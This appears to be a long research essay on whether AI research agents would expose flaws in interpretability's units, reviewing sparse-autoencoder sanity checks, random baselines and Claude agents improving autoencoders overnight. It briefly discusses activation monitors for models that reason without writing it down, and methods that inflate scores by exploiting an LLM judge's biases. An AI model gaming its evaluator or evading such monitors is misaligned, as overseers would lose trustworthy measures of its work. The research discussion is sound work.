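# Would automated research expose the flaws in interpretability's features and circuits faster?

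## What the argument says and what it assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by examining its internal parts. Much of this work assumes that those parts include features and circuits. A feature is a property that the network supposedly represents, such as "this text is in Arabic". A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think carries out one task. Features and circuits make up most of the field's current ontology, the kinds of unit that researchers assume a network consists of.

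Features and circuits may be the wrong units for understanding a model. If they are, and AI research agents (language models that plan, run and interpret experiments with little human direction) label millions of features and trace thousands of circuits, all of that work would inherit the error and could make it harder to abandon. This is the amplification worry. Descriptions are already easy to produce in bulk. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released machine-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta with roughly 459,000 neurons. On automated metrics, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. If single neurons are the wrong thing to describe, all of these descriptions rest on that mistake.

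The reply is that automation would also expose a wrong ontology sooner than human researchers would on their own. A wrong ontology should produce labels that fail on new text, circuits that stop working when the prompt changes, and "features" that turn up just as readily in a network that has learned nothing. Human researchers have little time to look for these signs, but agents could look thousands of times. They could also compare rival decompositions of the same network, which are different ways of splitting its activations or weights into parts that are meant to be meaningful.

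### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and rewrites the list at every layer. A list of D numbers is a point in D-dimensional space. Researchers usually hypothesize that a feature corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the further a point lies along the "Arabic" direction, the more strongly the network represents the text as Arabic.

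Early researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one feature, but many neurons responded to several unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition. A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are active at any moment, a network can give each feature its own direction and represent many more features than it has dimensions, with only a little interference between them. A single neuron then contributes to many features, so it appears to respond to a mix of unrelated inputs.

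If that is right, researchers have to recover the hidden directions, and their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into M numbers, with M usually much larger than D:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions v₁ to v_M, each weighted by one of those numbers, plus a constant c:

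x̂ = c + f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + f_M(x)·v_M

Training adjusts all of this to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x))

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes activity, which pushes most of the M numbers to zero for any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the activity penalty and keep only the few largest numbers. Each of the M units is called a latent, and the set of directions is called the dictionary. Researchers hope that latents correspond to features, but the formula doesn't guarantee this because no term depends on what the network later does with x.

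Latents don't come with labels, so a language model reads passages on which a latent is most active and writes a short description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in new passages. The accuracy of these predictions is called the label score, or autointerp score. It measures how well the description matches the latent's activity on text, not whether the network uses the latent.

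A circuit describes how a model uses information to produce an output. Given "Harry Potter raised his wand, and Harry", many language models predict "Potter". The accepted explanation involves two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. A head in an early layer marks each word with the identity of the word before it. A head in a later layer locates the word marked as following "Harry", which is "Potter", and copies it forward. Researchers test such an explanation by switching a head off, or by overwriting its activations with those from another prompt, and checking whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.

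In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that understanding the circuits its tools revealed took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. It suggested that analyzing the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning might require AI assistance. There is therefore a shortage of labor for checking features and circuits, whether or not they are the right concepts for describing a model.

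### How the units could be wrong

Suppose an image network represents colored shapes with six directions, three for colors and three for shapes. A wide sparse autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by learning nine latents instead, one for each color-shape combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square", because each picture then needs one active latent rather than two. Researchers could label all nine accurately even though the network doesn't use any of them as a unit of computation. The latents would be dictionary artifacts, patterns that come from the autoencoder, its training or the data rather than from what the network has learned.

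A defender of sparse autoencoders can say that the nine latents still translate the network's contents into human terms, and that anyone who wants "red" can add up the three red ones. That seems fair if the aim is to know what information is present. It is a weaker defense if the aim is to predict what the network will do with a red hexagon, which the network may handle perfectly well even though the nine-latent dictionary has no entry for it.

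Artifacts can also come from the data alone. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its main methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. That would require more falsification attempts, meaning experiments that could produce evidence against a stated claim.

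Other known faults concern stability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. One latent in a small dictionary can split into many in a larger one, as when a latent for "dog" is replaced by latents for individual breeds. A general latent can fail to activate on cases that a more specific latent has absorbed. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce different dictionaries from the same network, which is a problem if the dictionary is supposed to capture the features the network itself uses.

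All of these are faults in particular dictionaries, and a better method might fix them. A deeper doubt is whether everything in a network is a feature. The modest version of this claim, that networks represent some properties as directions, has good support. Researchers have found many directions that change a model's behavior in the expected way when strengthened or weakened. The strong version, that a complete catalog of features would completely describe the network, could easily be false. A chess program may never make an illegal knight move and yet contain no direction that represents the rule for knights, because the knowledge may be spread over many small calculations that together produce only legal moves. If so, no dictionary, however wide, will list the rule. A plan to list every feature and check each for danger would miss whatever the network does in this way. Agents would probably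 also find these omissions harder to catch than artifacts, because an omission leaves no entry to examine.

The dispute over units became unusually open in the fall of 2026. In October Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire and had helped develop the study of single neurons at OpenAI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata attributed the tangled look of InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for viewing neurons. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. According to a Newsroom America article, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata interprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape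 that cats and cars share.

Cammarata advises researchers to study neurons directly and to "run experiments at agentic scale to test explanations". A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does some of this for language models. It had agents write descriptions of neurons, scored the descriptions in several ways, and compared neurons with random directions as a baseline. Two researchers quoted in the same Newsroom America article are unpersuaded. Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings is understood.

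The worry that automation amplifies mistakes applies whichever units turn out to be the wrong ones. If Cammarata is right, many researchers have spent years training dictionaries to solve a problem that did not exist, and automated labeling has been multiplying the results. If not, Goodfire's agents are now doing much the same with neurons.

### Three premises

For cheap labor to expose such errors faster than it compounds them, three things have to hold:

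1. Many cheap attempts will find artifacts that a few expensive attempts miss.
2. Researchers and agents will look for refutations, and will report the ones they find.
3. Somebody can judge the results, both to tell a real refutation from a botched experiment and to say which of two decompositions is better.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the first of these and shows the reply in its most attractive form. Suppose a dictionary contains a flaw, and each attempt at refutation has probability p of exposing it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02, ten attempts have an 18% chance of finding the flaw, and two hundred have a 98% chance.

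But agents are unlikely to be independent. Copies of one language model have learned from the same papers and will tend to use the same software and tests. Suppose there is a 60% chance that all the attempts share a blind spot that hides the flaw. Two hundred attempts then have only a 39% chance of finding it (0.4 × 0.98), and more attempts cannot raise that above 40%. In this example, varying the methods helps more than adding attempts. Dividing the same two hundred attempts equally between two methods, each with its own independent 60% chance of a blind spot, raises the chance of finding the flaw to 57%.

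The colored shapes show what a blind spot might look like. Two hundred agents could each test the nine labels on fresh pictures and report that the labels are accurate. One agent with a different idea could measure how the activations change when a red circle becomes a blue circle, add that change to the activations for a red square, and see whether the network now treats the square as blue. If it does, the network has a color direction that works across shapes, and the nine-latent dictionary has missed it. Finding this flaw depends on having the idea for the test, and it is not obvious that more agents would produce more such ideas.

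Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly refutes a sound claim one time in twenty, two hundred tests of sound claims yield about ten false refutations. This is the same as the problem in the salmon study, except that here the false positives come from the critics' tests. A large increase in the number of attempted refutations therefore makes the ability to judge them more important.

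Whether anyone will look for refutations depends partly on incentives, since both researchers and agents may earn more credit for explanations. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence about agents' habits. It describes a twelve-week experiment in which research agents shared a preprint server. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But correcting a number in one's own study is a smaller step than questioning the units in which the whole field works.

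The large laboratories will direct many of the agents, so what they want from interpretability also matters. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress empirically. Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted substantially toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Reading their output therefore catches less, and the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

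I would expect this to cut both ways.

A team that has put less work into full decomposition has less reason to defend it, but also less reason to fund agents used only to test whether the decomposition was right. A monitor built on the wrong units could then go into service before anyone checks them.

The remaining premise, that somebody can judge the results, has the most developed argument behind it. Advocates of automating interpretability argue that the field suits machines because its progress can be checked automatically. They start from questions about a network that take a lot of computation to answer by brute force but have answers that are easy to verify, such as which of several training examples would improve the network most. One agent develops an interpretability method, and a separate agent applies it to questions the developer never saw. The developer earns a reward only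 if the method makes the second agent more accurate, or lets it use less computation, than it manages without help, so a method that only produces appealing explanations earns nothing.

The advocates concede that the scheme needs objectives that someone can specify exactly, and that nobody has such a score for whether a model is secretly pursuing a long-term goal. Using a language model as the judge would not solve this, because methods would then raise their scores by exploiting the judge's biases. The advocates also concede that the winning method might be a collection of tricks for particular tasks, with no systematic account of the network. This last concession matters most for the ontology, because a good score shows that a decomposition is useful, and a decomposition can be useful without matching the units that the network computes with, as the nine colored shapes would be.

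Evidence from a neighboring field fits this division. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to train a model out of ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, and measured success with public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because researchers can use a benchmark to tell whether a fix works. They contrast them with tasks where flawed human judgment could let an agent's errors go unnoticed. Choosing between neurons and dictionary latents looks closer to the tasks that rely on human judgment, at least until researchers agree on a test.

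Prediction is one candidate for such a test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an agentic pipeline that finds unexpected behavior in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and observing what changes. They then asked other agents to predict the outcomes of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. Automated experiments did produce a clear, published negative result here, but it is less clear whether the fault lies in the tools, in how the agents used them, or in the field's assumptions about what can be read from activations.

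## Testing sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Random baselines are a simpler and more decisive test of label scores. If a good score shows that a dictionary has found what a network learned, the score should drop when the network has learned nothing. Researchers can check this by giving the network random weights. They can also leave the network unchanged, fix part of the autoencoder at random values, and see how much worse the dictionary does. People designed both tests, but each has only a few steps, which a research agent could repeat on any new dictionary.

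### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) put random weights to the test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, released in January 2025. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions of itself:

- the model's actual starting weights, from before any training
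- a version with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the mean and variance of the trained matrix
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the tables that turn tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors and back

They also needed a control in which labels should fail. They kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh noise for every token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

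The team trained autoencoders on many layers of each version and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each latent. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and judged from the description whether the right tokens were marked. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

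Trained and randomized networks had similar scores, and the control scored far below both. In the largest model, labels for the trained version got worse in the later layers. Results were similar with ten times as much training data. On the 1-billion-parameter model, a tiny dictionary with only four latents active at a time also got similar label scores, but its reconstructions were clearly worse.

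The latents themselves make the result less mysterious. In a fully randomized network, one latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Mississippi, in a company called Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. (The labeling model described it, badly, as nouns for people or things with authority over something.) A network can produce latents like this without learning anything, as a little algebra shows. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random weight matrix W turns this into

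Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The list z is the same and only the directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still recover z. In a language model, each token starts from the same vector every time, and its identity can survive many random layers. The control breaks this link between a token and its starting vector. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with a nonlinearity can make their inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect matters more.

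They did find that trained and randomized networks differ in how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. This spread grows with depth in trained models but stays low in randomized ones. Only trained models had latents that responded to varied tokens and still had accurate labels, as latents for abstract concepts should. The team therefore faults the average label score, and says autoencoders may well capture things in trained models that random ones lack.

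Other groups have repeated the comparison. For *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-1B before and after the model itself was trained. Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but two other tests clearly separated it from the untrained one. One of these, sparse probing, measures how well a single latent can sort texts by a known concept such as profession or language. The other starts with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Researchers switch off the latents linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart.

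On a third test, the random model scored higher than the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because classifiers built on the random model start from a lower accuracy. The same caution applies to the favorable sparse probing result. A classifier that uses the activations directly, without a dictionary, reaches 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so some of the gap in sparse probing comes from the network and not from the dictionary.

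*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high label scores for latents from a randomly initialized GPT-2. Those latents did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained with a different random seed. Stability is therefore a useful second check, but it is weak by itself, because an autoencoder could learn the nine color-shape latents of the earlier example on every run even though they are the wrong units.

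### Known features in a synthetic world

In February 2026 Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) moved the randomness from the network to the dictionary, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with a case where they knew the right answer because they had made it up. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. They then gave autoencoders exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. (The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

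When every direction was equally common, the two autoencoder designs in the main comparison explained about 67% of the variance in the activations and recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. Three of the four designs tested there explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, recovered 43%.

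Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right dictionary. Whether the result condemns autoencoders is less clear, because the task is very hard. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has a rule of thumb that efficient methods need a small multiple of k·ln(N/k) dimensions to recover k active directions out of N. Here k·ln(N/k) is 20 × ln(160), or about 100, so the rule requires a small multiple of 100 dimensions, and the test supplies only 100. Even an encoder given all 3,200 directions might struggle to tell which 20 were active. In the uneven version, the rarest directions appear about once in 300,000 samples, so an autoencoder gains almost nothing by learning them. Nobody knows whether real networks pack so many directions into so few dimensions.

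TopK's 43% shows that the task isn't hopeless, and TopK also did best when Korznikov and colleagues tested SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. But on real activations, crippled versions of TopK came about as close to the original as crippled versions of other designs did to theirs. They conclude that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the synthetic setup. The results also fit the possibility that the advantage is real and the scores available for language models can't detect it.

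### Dictionaries with random parts

For the tests on language models, the team used two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries were large, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Alongside ordinary autoencoders they trained three kinds of baseline on the same data:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent's direction stays at its random starting value. The encoder trains normally.
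- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The paper's abstract compares random baselines with trained sparse autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma. The baselines scored 0.87 against the autoencoders' 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test copies some latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". An edit scores well if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

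Those numbers come from two different random dictionaries. The label and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder (a later version of the paper gives its label score as 0.88). The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, in a variant whose random directions follow the overall spread of the real activations. No single baseline performed about as well as the trained autoencoder on all three measures. The table shows results for one autoencoder design, BatchTopK, with about 160 active latents.

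| Constraint on the autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within cosine 0.80 of random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions within cosine 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Directions within cosine 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Directions fixed, uniformly random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Directions fixed, random but matched to the data's spread | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
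| Encoder fixed, uniformly random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The strongest baseline is also the least random. A direction v with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training is free to choose u, so the latent can have a cosine of 0.6 with something the network really represents. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which makes 0.6 a very strong alignment. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. That is correct if "within reach" means that the latent can point exactly at the feature. A latent that points partly at the feature can still be useful, particularly when many latents are active and their random parts partly cancel.

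We can check this in the middle rows of the table. Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.90 and then 0.95 reduces the largest possible learned part from 0.6 to 0.44 and then 0.31, while the editing score falls from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68. With no learned part, the score is 0.56. The team reasonably emphasizes how little the score changes between 0.80 and 0.95, but the larger drop when the learned part is removed suggests that even a small learned part accounts for much of the gain in editing.

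The drop in the editing score is also larger than it looks. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. A decoder with fixed directions improves on that by roughly a quarter as much as the ordinary dictionary does.

Freezing the decoder is an odd way to test labels, because a label describes when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. In both decoder baselines the encoder could learn freely, so their high label scores don't show that random patterns of activity look meaningful. Freezing the encoder tests this directly, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 in that baseline. The high scores in the decoder baselines still matter for anyone who uses a label to choose a direction for steering the model, because a latent can have an accurate label while its direction is mostly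 random.

The paper's claim that the baselines "match" ordinary autoencoders is too strong given its own statistics. Out of 30 comparisons per measure, ordinary autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality because each condition had only three runs. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even ordinary autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so there was almost no performance for the baselines to match. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, treats layer 12 as the informative comparison.

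Some of the gaps also widen when more latents are allowed per concept. With five latents instead of one, the ordinary dictionary scores 0.85 on probing at layer 12, the better frozen decoder 0.80 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.72. If dictionaries represent concepts in small groups of latents, the single-latent score understates what training adds. The team replies that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, so defending dictionaries on the basis of groups would give up the method's main use.

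The remaining criticism is of the scores. A dictionary with a fixed random encoder or decoder should do far worse than an ordinary one, but on probing it scores only 0.03 to 0.08 lower. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance. High scores on these tests therefore can't show whether a dictionary has found the network's features.

The paper's February abstract concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but the later version calls its findings a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites the result as one reason to audit benchmark scores, some of which are also noisy.

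### Tests that ordinary dictionaries pass

Better evidence for dictionaries comes from tests with a known answer, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes two. The first uses models that play chess, where researchers can check latents against the state of the board. Dictionaries from trained models do much better on this test than dictionaries from random ones. The second uses a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 that identifies the recipient in sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". When Makelov and colleagues tried to control this circuit by editing a few latents, dictionaries with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than ordinary ones. Both tests depend on people already knowing a lot about the task, so they are hard to extend to the parts of a model that nobody understands.

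Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use human annotations to test sparse autoencoders on image models. They match groups of latents to attributes that people have marked in pictures, such as a bird's striped belly. They then make pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, and check whether the matched latents switch on when the attribute is present and off when it is absent. The matching score and this on/off test were the only metrics they tried that reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They also subtract an untrained autoencoder's matching score from each result, because a bigger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match.

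This is good evidence that training finds something and that a suitable metric can detect it. It doesn't settle the dispute with Korznikov and colleagues, because an autoencoder with entirely random weights is much easier to beat than a soft-frozen one, and the metrics cover only concepts that someone has annotated.

Steering results have also been used to defend sparse autoencoders. An earlier study had found that they did worse than simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for pushing a model's output toward a chosen concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal. They selected and labeled latents with a supervised pipeline, and the autoencoders then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from choosing the wrong latents. This doesn't show that the dictionary contains the network's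 own units, because a careful search through a soft-frozen dictionary might also find good steering directions. Running the same pipeline on a soft-frozen dictionary would test that possibility.

### Cost and delay

Korznikov and colleagues report that each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines. That adds 36 GPU-hours, or $72 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training the design and its baselines three times each would take 144 GPU-hours and cost about $290. If every run in the paper's main comparisons was a separate training run, they needed 108 autoencoders and about 1,300 GPU-hours, or roughly $2,600 at the same price.

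Scoring takes even less computing. The full set of tests in *SAEBench* takes under two hours per autoencoder on a consumer graphics card, after a one-time setup of about two and a half hours. Smaller training jobs are also faster. *Latent Terms* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to text-search models, reports under two hours per run on one A100. These figures leave out salaries, which would probably exceed the computing bill and are the part of the cost that agents could reduce.

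The tests needed few resources but came late. OpenAI researchers introduced label scores for neurons in May 2023, and two groups were using them on sparse autoencoders by that October. The random-weight test came 15 months after that, and the frozen baselines after 28 months. In the meantime, researchers published many new autoencoder designs and often cited label scores as evidence for them.

Researchers had used similar tests before. In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomized the weights of image classifiers and found that some popular methods for explaining their decisions produced much the same pictures as before. One of the two October 2023 papers, from Anthropic, included a dictionary trained on a one-layer language model with random weights. Makelov and colleagues had used a frozen decoder before Korznikov's team did.

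A shortage of labor explains some of the delay, but probably not most of it. The original way of scoring labels took a lot of compute, because a model had to simulate a latent's activity token by token. A method that needed less compute, with open-source code, appeared in October 2024. Heap and colleagues built on it and released their results three months later, which suggests that the compute needed for scoring had been holding the test back. The delay in testing frozen baselines is harder to explain this way. SAEBench was available from December 2024, but nobody published this comparison across its standard scores for another 14 months. It seems that nobody had decided to apply a known test to numbers the field already relied on. Cheap agents would have shortened the wait only if somebody had asked them to run the test or they had thought of it themselves.

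Agents look more useful once a test has been published. By October 2026, researchers were running the random-baseline control on their own claims. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on example answers leaves a detectable trace in its activations. The researchers first measured the trace with a sparse autoencoder, then replaced the autoencoder with a dictionary of random directions, which needs no training, and detected the trace just as well. They concluded that their result was not evidence about the autoencoder's features, and noted that they had tried only one random dictionary. A month later, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared five ordinary autoencoders with five that had random decoders, as a routine check.

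Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations, or crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models. They say the same protocol would apply to both. An agent could run it without a new idea, but someone would still have to notice how random each baseline was, as with the soft-frozen decoder.

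## An AI agent's search for better sparse autoencoders on synthetic data

In March 2026 David Chanin of University College London asked an agent to invent a better sparse autoencoder, a more open task than repeating a published test. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026), he describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to run experiments overnight and finding a large improvement in the morning. Because the features were artificial, the agent could measure its progress by comparing each dictionary with the true features.

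### Activations made from known features

The data came from a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, had built as a stand-in for a language model's activations. Its standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features, each of which is a fixed, nearly random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The software generates each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature and switches the feature on if the number passes a threshold. The thresholds make a few features very common (up to 40% of activations) and most of them rare (down to 0.05%). The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to appear together.
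2. It gives each active feature a random strength.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A "golden retriever" feature could be active only when "dog" is, and its strength would rise and fall with that of "dog". Two children of the same parent are never active together.
4. It multiplies each active direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant, just as an autoencoder's decoder does.

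On average, about 34 of the 16,384 features are active. A rule of thumb from compressed sensing is that recovering them takes a small multiple of 34 × ln(16,384/34) dimensions, which is about 210. The benchmark has 3.7 times that number, a margin that the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues lacked. The task is still hard, partly because the autoencoders have only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately chose this number because they expect any dictionary for a real language model to be too small as well.

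Two scores compare a dictionary with the true features. For F1, the software pairs each latent with the feature whose direction is most similar. Precision is the share of the latent's activity that coincides with the feature, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 scores about 0.85, and the benchmark reports the average over all latents. The other score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is based on directions, not activity. The software pairs latents with features one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the cosines of the pairs. A dictionary can do well on one score and badly on the other, much as the soft-frozen decoders had accurate labels but mostly random directions.

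The Matryoshka autoencoder was the best of the five designs in the original comparison, with an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. It reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger and larger groups that contain the first, which pushes general features into the first group. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the correct answers to train a separate linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.97.

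### The research sprints

Chanin ran Claude in a loop on a server. On each pass, which Chanin calls a research sprint, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an autoencoder and wrote a report. Training took about 20 minutes on one GPU, which allowed for about 30 runs in a ten-hour night. While the loop was running, Chanin steered the work by adding or deleting ideas in the text file that held Claude's instructions.

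F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional input from Chanin, it reached 0.97, matching the classifiers trained on the correct answers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. A dictionary this small probably can't reach 1.0, since a 4,096-direction decoder scored only about 0.87 even when Chanin gave it the true activity of the features. Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between the starting score and 0.87.

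Five changes produced the gains, and they had different origins:

| Change | Origin |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active latents and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Shield the inner Matryoshka groups from one another's errors | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Add a correction step to the encoder (LISTA) | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
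| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed examples | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sort latents by how often they are active before forming the Matryoshka groups | Chanin |

The correction step impressed Chanin most. An ordinary encoder scores every latent in one pass and keeps the highest. This causes mistakes when directions overlap, because a strong feature also raises the scores of latents that point partly the same way. Claude found *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, which trains a network to imitate a slow classical method for this problem, and adapted its algorithm, LISTA. If W holds the encoder's weights and V the dictionary's directions, and x is the activation after subtracting the decoder's constant, the new encoder works like this:

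- first scores: z = Wx + b, keeping only the highest, to give f
- leftover: r = x − Vf
- corrected scores: z′ = z + 0.3·Wr, again keeping only the highest

Suppose the encoder measures how far an activation points along each direction and can keep only two latents. The activation contains "dog" at strength 2 and "grass" at strength 0.8. The dictionary also has a "wolf" direction, which has a cosine of 0.5 with "dog" and 0 with "grass". The first scores are 2.0 for dog, 1.0 for wolf and 0.8 for grass, so the encoder wrongly keeps dog and wolf. Subtracting these two from the activation leaves 0.8 of grass and −1.0 of wolf. This remainder scores −0.5 for dog, −1.0 for wolf and 0.8 for grass. Adding 0.3 times these scores to the first ones gives 1.85 for dog, 0.70 for wolf and 1.04 for grass, so the encoder now keeps dog and grass.

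One correction worked best. With more than three, or with extra learned weights, the autoencoders explained more of the variance but tracked the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen something similar in matching pursuit, an older design that picks latents one at a time. As they packed the features more tightly, it explained more of the variance while its F1 and MCC fell. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild activations from the wrong features. In a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, this failure would look like progress to anyone judging by the reconstruction score.

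Chanin had not heard of LISTA, but a commenter on the post replied that researchers working on dictionaries in 2024 already knew classical algorithms of this kind. The example still gives some support to the argument about cheap labor, because a model trained on a wide range of work in neighboring fields may propose tests that a specialist would not.

### A second run

Bussmann, another researcher who works on sparse autoencoders, had given the same task to a group of Claude agents two weeks earlier. They reached an F1 of 0.989 by a different route, which they called leave-one-out refinement. After the encoder has chosen its latents, the method asks of each one whether the reconstruction would suffer without it. For a latent with activity f and direction v, it computes

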